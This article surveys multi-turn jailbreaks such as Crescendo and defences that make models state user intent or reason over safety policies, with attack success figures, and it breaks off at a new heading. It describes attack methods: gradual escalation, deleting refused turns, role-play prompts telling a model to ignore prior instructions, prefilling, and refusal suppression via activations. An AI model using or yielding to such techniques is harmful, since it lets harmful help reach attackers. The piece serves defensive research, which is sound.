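# Training language models to reason about cumulative user intent across a conversation

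## How a harmful goal can be spread over a conversation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that continue the text of a conversation one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions or help harassing someone. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to comply with such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks use a single message, for example one that disguises the request as fiction. A *multi-turn jailbreak* spreads the request over several messages in one conversation. *Gradual escalation* is a multi-turn jailbreak that moves from harmless questions to the harmful one in small steps.

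Gradual escalation is hard for a developer to defend against because the model may never receive a message that looks like the ones it learned to refuse. In one proposed defence, before answering, the model writes a *reasoning trace*, text that the user usually doesn't see, in which it works out the user's goal across the whole conversation or checks the conversation against safety rules. Whether this works better than training on examples of refusal without reasoning depends a lot on what that training misses.

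### Four questions about a runner

In an invented conversation, a user asks how fitness apps share running routes, and the model explains the privacy settings. The user then asks what a public route reveals, and the model answers that routes tend to start and finish near the runner's home. In the third message, the user asks how to find a person's account from a first name and a town, and in the fourth, the user asks when that person is away from home.

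Any of these messages could come from someone harmless. People who have just bought a running watch ask about route sharing, and privacy guides explain what a route reveals. Old teammates look each other up by first name and town, and a neighbour with a parcel to deliver may want to know when somebody is out. Who "that person" is isn't even clear from the fourth message alone. But together the four messages suggest stalking, because they look like the work of someone who has picked out a runner and wants to learn her address and routine. They don't prove it, because a runner who is afraid of a former partner might ask much the same questions to see what he could find out about her.

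Here u_t is the user's t-th message and a_t is the model's reply to it. The *conversation so far* at turn t is the sequence (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, ..., u_t), which contains every message up to and including the one the model must now answer. Some papers call it the trajectory. At the fourth turn of the running-route conversation, it contains four user messages and three replies. *Cumulative intent* is the goal that the user's messages indicate when read together.

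*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, puts a similar idea into formulas. An attacker has a harmful target T. At each turn, the attacker chooses a query based on T and the conversation history, the model generates a reply from the query and the history, and a judge scores the reply against T. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a set threshold within N turns. Only the attacker's and judge's formulas include T. A model that reasons about cumulative intent is in effect estimating T from the history, without knowing whether T exists.

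The same survey distinguishes between defences that can observe a single turn, a whole session, or several linked sessions. A user who asked each question about the runner in a fresh chat would get past a defence that reads one conversation at a time, however well the model reasons. In the survey's experiments on attacks within one conversation, success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the steps than on extra context or extra queries.

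### Crescendo

The standard example of gradual escalation is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in the Microsoft paper *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attacker opens with a general question on a topic close to the forbidden one, then repeatedly asks the model to take something it has just written a little further. The paper compares this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. A filter that scans the user's messages for malicious text finds none, because the sensitive material appears in the model's own replies and the user only has to refer back to it.

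To see how much earlier turns matter, Russinovich and colleagues took a mild target, getting Meta's Llama-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word, and split it into three requests. They estimated compliance from the first word of the reply, because the model tended to open with "Sure" when it complied and with "I", as in "I cannot", when it refused. The middle request had about a 36.2% chance of success on its own and a 99.99% chance after the opening request. The final request succeeded 99.9% of the time after both earlier requests, but only 17.3% of the time without the opening one. When they reworded the final request to name the swear word instead of referring back to it, success fell below 1%, even after the same two turns. This is one model and one short script, so the exact percentages carry little weight, but the size of the last drop is still notable.

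They also gave the model its own previous reply one sentence at a time and found that the probability of compliance rose as sentences accumulated. It still rose when they removed the most influential sentence, so no single phrase was responsible. The pattern broke where the model had written a reminder of the task, such as a remark that the word is controversial. This is a small observation about profanity in one older model, but it suggests that defences that make the model state the user's goal could help, because they deliberately add a similar reminder to the text.

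The paper's automated version, Crescendomation, uses a second language model to write the messages. When the target refuses, the tool deletes the refused message from the target's history and tries another one. A user can do the same with the edit feature in an ordinary chat window. The conversation the target receives may therefore contain no earlier refusals, and a defence that relies on them will miss some persistent attackers.

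Crescendomation attempted 50 harmful tasks, with ten runs each. Against GPT-4, it succeeded in 56.2% of runs on average, and at least once on 49 of the 50 tasks. Against Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6% of runs on average, and at least once on all 50 tasks. The share of successful runs and the share of tasks with at least one success are both called the *attack success rate* (ASR), which in general means the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains harmful content. The ASR against GPT-4 is therefore 56% if every run is counted, but 98% if one success in ten runs is enough. Two ASRs are comparable only if the testers counted runs and judged success in the same way.

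Other teams soon showed that defences with excellent scores on single messages could fail over several turns. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced human testers had up to 30 minutes per attempt against four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. They broke one of these, Cygnet, on 70.4% of the harmful goals, whereas its makers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Of the successful jailbreaks on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, 91.62% took more than one turn. Human testers with 30 minutes differ from automated attacks in more than the number of turns, and the paper urges caution in comparing the two.

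Automated attacks have the same effect, though. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo on a model with "circuit breakers", a defence that works on the model's internal activations, and an automated scorer counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful. The scorer sometimes disagreed with the paper's definition of success, so the figure is rough. The practical lesson is to test a defence on *held-out attacks*, meaning attack methods not used to produce its training data.

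### What a defence could judge

When the fourth message about the runner arrives, a defence could judge the message itself, the user's goal, or the harm the next answer would do, and these judgments can differ.

Judging the last message is cheap, and it lets the question through. Gradual escalation exists to exploit exactly this check.

Judging the goal means estimating cumulative intent from the conversation so far, and a defence that did this would probably flag the conversation here. But the estimate is a guess about a person, so the defence may also flag the frightened runner. It can also refuse harmless requests. If the same user's fifth message asked which shoes grip best on wet pavements, a defence that refused every request from someone it had judged to be a stalker would not answer.

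A defence based on the harm of the next answer would allow the shoe advice, because it doesn't help anyone find a person. It would withhold a method for using a named stranger's running routes to work out when she is away, because the method is dangerous if misused, whatever this user wants it for. It still needs the earlier messages to identify whom the question is about. It can also miss harm that is spread over several answers. Privacy guides already explain what routes reveal, and the account search is an ordinary search, so a defence based only on what each answer adds may not withhold any of them.

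The model itself can do the judging, or a separate *guard model* can read the conversation and decide whether the main model may answer. Both approaches risk *over-refusal*, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, so any test of a defence has to measure that too. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, points out in *Toward a safer future* (2026) that a score counting only refusals would rank a model that refused everything first. The firm's Safety Index therefore combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones of the same type.

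### Refusal training and the first few words

*Refusal training* is the usual approach and the baseline for judging whether written reasoning helps. Developers train the model on harmful prompts or conversations paired with refusals, without any written reasoning about the user's goal. They mostly use *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs, or *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a scorer rates the model's own outputs and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

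*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows that safety training had changed much less than people supposed. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 330 harmful instructions with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The base version of the model, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but the rate fell to 2.1% when its replies were forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary writing that a text that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline. Safety training could therefore get nearly all of its measured effect by making those opening words more likely.

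They checked whether it had taken that shortcut. They gave the trained model and the base model the same harmful answers and compared the two models' next-token probabilities at each position. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. Forcing the trained model to begin with a few tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate of harmful output from near zero to over 50%.

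Gaps in both training methods would produce this result. People who write SFT examples don't write replies that start to help with a crime and then break off. RL scores only what the model produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for how it would continue one.

Qi and colleagues studied single requests, so applying their work to gradual escalation is an inference, though a natural one. Crescendo's earlier turns raised the probability that the reply would open with "Sure", and if a model's refusals depend mostly on its opening words, little then prevents it from giving the rest of a harmful answer.

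Later work has shown that the shallowness isn't inevitable. Qi and colleagues themselves trained on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the model more robust. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states reflect harmfulness deep into an answer, but that the signal is clear only if one inserts, partway through, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Between the 20th and the 100th token, average suppression of unsafe text was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one. Refusal training in 2026 can therefore be a stronger baseline than it was in 2024, and comparing written reasoning only with the older kind overstates the advantage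 of reasoning.

### How vulnerable models are in 2026

The broadest recent test of attacks over several turns comes from the network company Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, ran 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks against 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. A selection of their results, as ASR in per cent:

| Model | Single message | Several turns |
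|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe on single messages, but one is more than twice as vulnerable as the other over several turns. All three of Amazon's Nova models were safer over several turns than on single messages, perhaps partly because the single prompts already used disguises such as paraphrase and impersonation. Crescendo-style attacks, which escalate gradually, had an average success rate of 20.04% across the models. This was the lowest of the five attack families, and role-play had the highest at 29.89%. A defence tuned only to gradual escalation would therefore leave models open to other multi-turn jailbreaks.

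Cisco chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters used in finished products, so these are not the rates an ordinary chat user would see. However, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers also used gradual steering to get information about biological weapons from the finished products ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Open-weight models did worse as a group. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) measured multi-turn attack success rates for them between 25.86% and 92.78%, two to ten times the single-turn rates.

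Newer models do better, at least on the most dangerous topics. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the listed chances were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker pools single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so it can't show how much of the remaining risk comes from long conversations. Even at 1.4%, fifty attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

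Safeguards also vary between models. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimated the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost an attacker more than $14,000.

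In the Cisco table, Grok 4.1 Fast had a multi-turn ASR of 88.30% with its reasoning mode off and a still high 43.47% with it on, under otherwise identical testing. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), which repeated an adaptive multi-turn attack on very large models, also found that a thinking mode helped, while model size did not predict robustness. Both results involve general reasoning modes, and neither shows that the model used the extra text to work out what the user wanted.

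## Making the model state the user's goal before it answers

A developer can start by prompting the model to work out the user's goal. This needs no training and works with any model, including one whose weights the developer can't change. It does well against jailbreaks copied from the internet but much worse against an attacker who keeps rewriting the request. Training the model to state the goal partly reduces this weakness.

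### Intention Analysis

Many single-message jailbreaks bury a harmful question in a long cover story, such as a role-play, and the model follows the story and loses track of the question. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-stage method that makes the model deal with the question separately from the story.

In the analysis stage, the developer's instruction goes in front of the user's message. It tells the model to identify the essential intention behind the message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality, and not to answer yet. The reply has to begin with "The essential intention of the query is". In the answer stage, the model receives that whole exchange and a second instruction, which tells it to answer the original message while keeping to its own security restrictions. With s for the system prompt (the developer's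 standing instructions), u for the user's message, and p_1 and p_2 for the two added instructions, the procedure is:

r_1 = LLM(s, p_1 + u)

r_2 = LLM(s, p_1 + u, r_1, p_2)

Only r_2 counts as the answer.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on eight models. The attacks included jailbreak templates from online communities, a nested-story template, and strings of characters that an algorithm had optimised to make models comply. For the five models that were easiest to jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 72.7% to 3.79%. For the three that were already fairly robust, it fell from 13.8% to 0.1%.

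These figures need some care because the scoring for most of the attacks was crude. A reply counted as harmful unless it contained a phrase from a fixed list, which included "illegal" and "unethical". A harmful answer with a warning that used either word would therefore pass as safe, and an instruction that mentions ethics and legality probably makes such warnings more common. For DAN, a set of community templates, a language model judged the replies instead. The ASR of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, still fell from 48.4% to 3.42% on that set, so the phrase list can't account for the whole effect.

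The prompt also lowered performance on ordinary requests. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by at most 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with those of a reference model, the win rate of Llama-3-8B fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and that of DeepSeek-67B from 86.4% to 78.6%.

### Does the stated goal do the work?

One experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits poorly with the idea behind the method. They replaced the goal the model had written with a blank placeholder or random tokens, then ran the answer stage as usual. The attack success rate rose as they replaced more of the goals. But even when they replaced every goal, it stayed below 10% on the DAN templates, far lower than with no defence.

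Much of the protection therefore doesn't depend on what the stated goal is. Zhang and colleagues credit the format of the two-stage exchange. The safety reminder in the answer stage might also help, but probably not enough to explain the result. Self-Reminder, a defence that wraps the user's message in reminders to be responsible, reduced Vicuna-7B's average ASR from 79.0% to 48.0%, while Intention Analysis reduced it to 2.85%. Another possible explanation is that the second instruction puts the developer's words between the attacker's cover story and the model's answer. This fits the attention measurements by Zhang and colleagues, in which the jailbreak text received much less attention in both stages than it did without the defence.

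The paper also reports that most of the models identified the intention behind more than 90% of one set of disguised prompts. It counted an analysis as successful if the reply began with the required phrase, because replies that began that way had turned out to state the goal correctly. This mostly measures whether the model followed the format. Even among models that passed almost every time, the share of harmful final answers ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B-Chat, so naming a harmful goal did not always stop a model from helping with it.

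### Bidirectional Intention Inference

Intention Analysis dealt with single messages. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs’ Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, applied the same idea to conversations. Their defence, BIID, adds one check before the answer and one after it:

1. The forward check puts the user's latest message, u_t, into a template that tells a model to state the underlying intent and decide whether to refuse. The output is a pair (I, d), where I is the stated intent and d is 1 for refusal and 0 otherwise.
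2. If the message passes, the main model writes its reply, a_t, from the conversation so far.
3. The backward check puts a_t into a second template, which tells a model to infer what the user must have wanted to get such a reply, and to decide again whether to refuse.

The backward check is meant for requests that look innocent because they are framed as, for example, education or fiction, since the reply may be plainly harmful even when the request wasn't.

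Tong and colleagues ran Crescendo and ActorAttack, another automated multi-turn attack, on harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. On Llama-3.1-8B, BIID cut Crescendo's success rate from 23% with no defence to 2%, and ActorAttack's from 47% to 0%. The best of seven other defences still let 23% of ActorAttack attempts through. Against Crescendo, though, a plain Self-Reminder prompt cut the success rate to 5%, and on the larger Llama-3.3-70B it matched BIID at 0%.

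They also used 144 multi-turn conversations from MHJ, 213 from SafeDialBench and 167 from CoSafe. MHJ contains jailbreaks by human testers, from the same study in which testers broke the Cygnet defence. CoSafe concentrates on requests that refer back to earlier messages, as "that person" does in the conversation about the runner. On MHJ, the undefended models had an ASR above 40%. The best rival defence reduced it to 7.91%, 14.07% or 19.37%, depending on the model, and BIID reduced it to nearly zero. On the other two sets, BIID reduced the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B to 1% and 2%.

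These are the best multi-turn results for any prompt-based method here, but they are weak evidence for reasoning about *cumulative* intent. In the paper's formulas, the forward check receives only the latest message and the backward check only the latest reply, without the earlier conversation. In the runner example, the forward check at the fourth turn would have to judge a question about when "that person" is away from home without knowing who that is. The backward check might do better if the reply repeated enough of the context.

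Tong and colleagues also recorded which check caught each attack. The forward check caught most ActorAttack attempts. Many Crescendo attempts passed both checks, but the final reply was still harmless. The researchers attribute this to attackers weakening the request until it no longer achieved its purpose. This is plausible, since 77% of Crescendo runs on the small Llama model failed even without a defence. A low Crescendo ASR therefore doesn't, by itself, show that the checks recognised gradual escalation.

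None of the seven competing methods made the model state an intent, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of stating one from the benefit of two extra yes-or-no decisions. The closest method, SelfDefense, has a model check its own output for harm. With it, ActorAttack still succeeded 24% of the time on the small Llama model, so BIID's extra steps do seem to help. The paper measured the downside for users only with AlpacaEval, whose general instructions are a poor test of over-refusal.

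Refusing one message also doesn't end an attack, since tools like Crescendomation try another. *D-Judge* (2026), a paper on a different multi-turn defence, describes attackers that also use a judge's feedback to rewrite the refused message. BIID's checks don't receive their own earlier verdicts, so they assess each rewritten message without taking those verdicts into account.

### How the prompt fails

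An instruction to analyse intent is in the same prompt as the attacker's text, so the attacker can contradict it. In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Intention Analysis on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B and found two ways this happens.

If a developer merges the two stages into one prompt to save time, the user's message can tell the model to ignore what came before and play an unrestricted character. In one example, the model then skipped the analysis and answered the harmful question. With two separate stages, the model wrote the required opening phrase and a fair description of the goal, but then carried on in character and wrote the harmful text inside the analysis. It refused in the answer stage, after it had already written the harmful text. Hiding the analysis from users would block this particular leak, but the example shows that the model can state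 the goal correctly and still pursue it a sentence later.

The one-prompt version of Intention Analysis failed more often than the two-stage version. On Llama-3.1-8B, two families of elaborate role-play jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, succeeded 18.33% and 15.33% of the time against the one-prompt version, and 9.33% and 8.67% of the time against the two-stage version. All four rates were higher on Qwen-2.5-14B. Chen and colleagues had a reason to look for weak spots in Intention Analysis, because they were comparing it with their own defence, but the failures are easy to recognise in the examples they print.

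Their own defence looks for passages in the user's message that match the reply the model is writing, without asking the model anything. It works on the theory that a harmful reply reveals which part of the message mattered, and it stops the reply if the matched text strongly activates the model's internal signal for refusal. Even an attacker with full access to the model's weights succeeded less than 7% of the time. Attackers who hid the matching passages tended to get off-topic replies or gibberish, while keeping the replies on topic exposed what they wanted. The test attacks were single prompts here too.

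The other weakness is that some models misread the goal. Zhang and colleagues found that for ChatGLM-6B, an older and weaker model, the one-prompt version reduced the attack success rate on one attack set only from 45.8% to 39.0%, while the two-stage version reduced it to 6.12%. For the stronger Vicuna-13B, the rate was about 1% with either version.

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) gives an example of a model misreading a user's goal. An attacker asked Qwen-2.5-7B how to break into a company's network, supposedly for a novel whose author was gravely ill. Under Intention Analysis, the model wrote that the user wanted technical detail for authentic storytelling, which accurately described the cover story, and then gave the instructions.

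How often this happens depends on how hard the attacker tries. Zhang and colleagues mostly used ready-made jailbreaks. Yeo and colleagues used PAIR, in which an attacking model writes a jailbreak prompt, then revises it using the target's response and a harmfulness score. They ran 15 attempts in parallel for up to three rounds and counted a success if any attempt got the maximum score. With Intention Analysis in place, PAIR still succeeded on 32% of harmful requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 60% for GPT-4.1-mini and 89% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

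### Intent-FT

If a model states the user's goal badly when asked, a developer can train it to state the goal well. Yeo and colleagues did this with Intent-FT, a small round of supervised fine-tuning.

They took 100 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, which pairs each disguised prompt with the plain request behind it. A stronger "teacher" model received both versions and wrote a short reasoning trace, from the target model's point of view, explaining how the disguised prompt leads to the plain request. The teacher ended the trace with a phrase such as "So the main intent of the instruction is to", followed by the goal, and then wrote a safe reply to go after it. The plain request gives the teacher the correct goal. It is the attacker's target T in the survey formula above, which a developer can know for training data but never for a real user.

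Each training example pairs the disguised prompt with the trace, enclosed in intent tags, and the safe reply. The target model never sees the plain request as input, so it has to learn to produce the request itself.

Training on harmful prompts alone would teach the model to expect harm in every prompt, so Yeo and colleagues added 500 harmless prompts, five for every harmful one, from a collection of reasoning problems. These prompts also have traces, in which the teacher states what the user is asking. For GPT-4.1-mini, which they trained through OpenAI's service, they used ten harmless prompts for every harmful one so that the service's moderation wouldn't reject the data.

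They left any verdict of "safe" or "harmful" out of the trace because they reasoned that a wrong verdict on a harmless prompt would push the rest of the reply towards a refusal. The model makes that judgement in the reply, after the closing tag. But in the examples they print, traces for harmful prompts describe the request as "disguised" and as an attempt to get round content restrictions, which is close to a verdict.

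When the trained model is in use, the developer appends the opening tag to every user message, so the model always begins its reply with a trace. This addresses the shallowness of ordinary refusal training, which depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. Yeo and colleagues looked at which words the model's internal layers favoured at the start of a reply. Before training, the layers favoured "I" and "cannot" for harmful prompts and "Here" for harmless ones. Afterwards they favoured neutral words such as "first" and "the" for both, and the choice between helping and refusing came later. The defence relies on the developer controlling the prompt, so someone running an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the tag out.

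### Results against single-prompt attacks

Yeo and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. Besides PAIR, the main test was the "adaptive attack", a hand-written template with a suffix that an algorithm keeps changing, for up to 200 steps and five restarts. The ASRs, in per cent, were:

| Model | Attack | No added defence | Safety fine-tuning | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
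|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88 | 98 | 32 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 90 | 92 | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99 | 100 | 89 | 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Adaptive | 99 | 94 | 92 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98 | 96 | 60 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Adaptive | 63 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

Safety fine-tuning, which here means ordinary refusal training, did almost nothing against PAIR and gave slightly worse results on Llama. Intent-FT was the best of the four in every row, but Qwen still had an ASR of 49% under the adaptive attack. Only answers scoring 10 out of 10 for harmfulness counted as successful attacks, so the table leaves out partly harmful answers. Qwen's average harmfulness score in the adaptive-attack row was 7.5 out of 10.

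The adaptive attack may also have been weaker against Intent-FT than against the others. It is normally guided by how likely the model is to start its reply with a chosen compliant word. Since an Intent-FT model always starts with a trace, Yeo and colleagues had the attack check for refusal phrases instead, which is probably a much coarser signal. None of their attacks was designed to plant a false goal in the trace, though that is the obvious next move for an attacker who knows about the method.

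Other attacks were even less successful. The attack success rate (ASR) of pre-filling, which gives the model the first words of a compliant answer, fell from 41% to 3% on Llama. In another test, the attacker fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples with compliant answers, and the defender added ten safety examples to the same data. The ASR on Llama was 71% when those ten examples were ordinary refusals and 0% for the Intent-FT model, whose examples included traces.

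An attacker who has the weights can also alter the model's internal activations to suppress refusals. A mild version of this attack worked on the undefended models but mostly failed on Intent-FT. A stronger version still worked, but it damaged the model. Llama with Intent-FT fell from 70.3% to 60.7% correct on questions about hazardous biology.

Intent-FT did little harm to the models' usefulness for ordinary users. On three reasoning benchmarks, Llama's scores fell by 4.8, 2.2 and 1.6 points, Qwen's stayed level or rose by up to 1.9, and GPT-4.1-mini's changed by at most 1.3. Yeo and colleagues also measured over-refusal on 250 harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam. Safety fine-tuning and Intention Analysis made the models refuse more of these prompts, but Intent-FT made Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refuse fewer than they had before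 any defence. Some of that improvement comes from the harmless training prompts, because Llama also refused less after training on those alone.

### What the training data contributed

In that last experiment, Llama learned to write out the user's goal before every answer when Yeo and colleagues trained it on only the 500 harmless prompts, but it remained easy to jailbreak. Its harmfulness fell steadily as they added disguised harmful prompts, and about 60 were enough for a robust defence. Writing down the goal is therefore not enough without training examples in which a disguised prompt has a harmful goal.

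The comparison with refusal training is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. The safety fine-tuning baseline used plain harmful prompts, while Intent-FT used disguised prompts and reasoning traces, and either difference could explain the gap. A clean test would be to train a model on the same 100 disguised prompts with the same refusals but without the traces.

Yeo and colleagues come close to this in an appendix, where they trained a version of Llama with no chat training on 20,000 general instructions plus 1,000 harmful examples, once with intent traces and once without. The version with traces was much more robust against PAIR and refused fewer harmless prompts, and the two versions scored almost the same on the reasoning benchmarks. Their description doesn't make clear whether the version without traces was trained on the disguised prompts or only plain ones, so it's uncertain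 how much of the improvement came from the traces.

The best evidence that the traces themselves matter comes from moving them between models. Yeo and colleagues collected PAIR prompts that had fully succeeded against undefended models, had an Intent-FT model write a trace for each, and gave the trace to an undefended model as extra context. GPT-4.1-mini then resisted nearly all of the prompts, and Llama resisted many more than before. Qwen improved only a little, perhaps because its original safety training was weaker. These models had no Intent-FT training, so the text of the trace must have made the difference. This doesn't quite contradict the finding that Intention Analysis still works when its goals are scrambled, because Intention Analysis also adds two safety instructions and a separate turn, which may account for most of its effect. Intent-FT traces also tend to explain how the disguise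 works, as well as stating the goal.

### From one message to a conversation

PAIR is a single-turn attack. The attacking model uses scores to rewrite its prompt over several rounds, but the target receives each version on its own, with no earlier messages. A target that resists 45 separate prompts therefore hasn't been tested against an attack like Crescendo, where its own earlier replies make the next step easier to accept.

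The training prompts and attack prompts in the Intent-FT paper are also all single messages. The appendices add the version trained from the base model and a comparison with separate safety classifiers, but no test in which the model receives a conversation. Whether Intent-FT lowers the ASR of gradual escalation is therefore unknown. It might, since the model has the earlier messages in its context when it writes the trace, but nothing in its training rewarded it for using them. At the fourth message about the runner, it could write that the user wants to know when someone is away from home, which is a correct reading of that message but leaves out everything that makes it worrying.

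The labelling recipe is also hard to apply to conversations. The teacher could explain how a disguised prompt leads to a plain request because the prompt contained the whole request. In the runner conversation, the first message is an ordinary question about fitness apps. Giving "stalking" as the goal in the trace at that point would be a guess that happened to be right, and training on such traces would teach the model to make the same guess about people who simply have a new running watch. Writers of training data for conversations have to decide at which message the stated goal should change, and single prompts offer no examples of that decision.

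## Making the model judge the request against safety rules before it answers

Some of the models described above named a harmful goal correctly and then helped with it. A developer can instead train the model to write whether the request breaks a rule or is harmful, which is closer to a decision. In a conversation, the model also has to guess less about the user. For example, a rule against helping anyone work out a private person's movements would cover the fourth message about the runner whatever the user's motive.

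### Deliberative alignment

The best-known method of this kind is the one OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used for its o-series of reasoning models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) blames jailbreaks and over-refusal partly on two features of ordinary safety training. Models had to answer at once, even in borderline cases, and they had to infer the rules from labelled examples because nobody showed them the rules. Constitutional AI, a method from the rival company Anthropic, does use written principles, but only to produce the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules, in five steps:

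1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It takes prompts sorted by safety category and puts the matching part of its safety policy in the system prompt. The model then writes a reasoning trace and an answer, and the trace refers to the policy.
3. A judge model that also has the policy scores these outputs, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the system prompts and uses the remaining data for SFT. Each example now has a prompt, a trace that refers to the policy, and an answer.
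5. In RL, the model answers more prompts, and the judge, still with the policy in front of it, supplies the reward.

Step 4 matters most because it deletes the policy from the prompt. If the policy stayed there, the model could learn to look up the rules. Without the policy, the model can only reproduce the traces by learning what the rules say and when they apply. People write the policy but don't have to write or label the example answers.

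Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* explains that OpenAI uses the judge to select for good reasoning during SFT but doesn't grade the reasoning during RL. This probably makes the reasoning traces more trustworthy, since a model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to write whatever the judge liked, regardless of how it reached its answer.

OpenAI's example trace deals with a request in ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The user told the model to answer without printing the decoded message. The model decodes a question about which payment methods would keep the police from tracing the owner of a porn site. It recalls that its policy forbids helping people break the law, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses. The model has to work out what the user wants before it can pick the right rule, so its policy judgement includes a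 statement of the user's goal.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI reported that its o1 model did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting the jailbreak prompts in StrongREJECT and answering the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest. Both sets consist of single prompts, and the announcement includes no multi-turn test. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of teaching o1 the safety policy, because o1 differs from the other models in many ways, including its long reasoning on every topic.

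The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) also argued in *On Deliberative Alignment* that attackers had designed the jailbreaks in these tests against models that didn't reason about policy, so new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself might do better. The same worry applies to Intent-FT.

Later research has had mixed results. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) found that training on refusals alone teaches models shortcuts, while training them to reason over guidelines generalises better to new attacks. This fits the earlier finding that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. But *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that models can keep unsafe behaviour from their base model even after deliberative alignment.

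OpenAI has since replaced its StrongREJECT test with one in which attackers probe the model and escalate over a conversation, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model in March. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better again. These results compare only OpenAI's own models, and GPT-5.4 was still far from safe in the outside test by Conley and Chang.

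OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a stricter test, in which attackers adapt to the model's answers. OpenAI held these attackers out of training and says they were quite different from the ones used in training. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. GPT-6 Astra beat earlier models on this test.

The same card describes a test that comes even closer to measuring cumulative intent. It uses difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent can become clear from the whole conversation but typically not from any single message. GPT-6 Astra made large gains here too. OpenAI also ran these conversations with "safety context", a safeguard outside the model that combines warning signs from several conversations. Such a safeguard could help with the user who asks each question about the runner in a fresh chat.

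These results show that OpenAI's reasoning models have become more robust in multi-turn conversations, but not why. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's improvement to new robustness training, and neither system card compares a model with an otherwise identical one trained only to refuse.

### Combining the goal and the judgement

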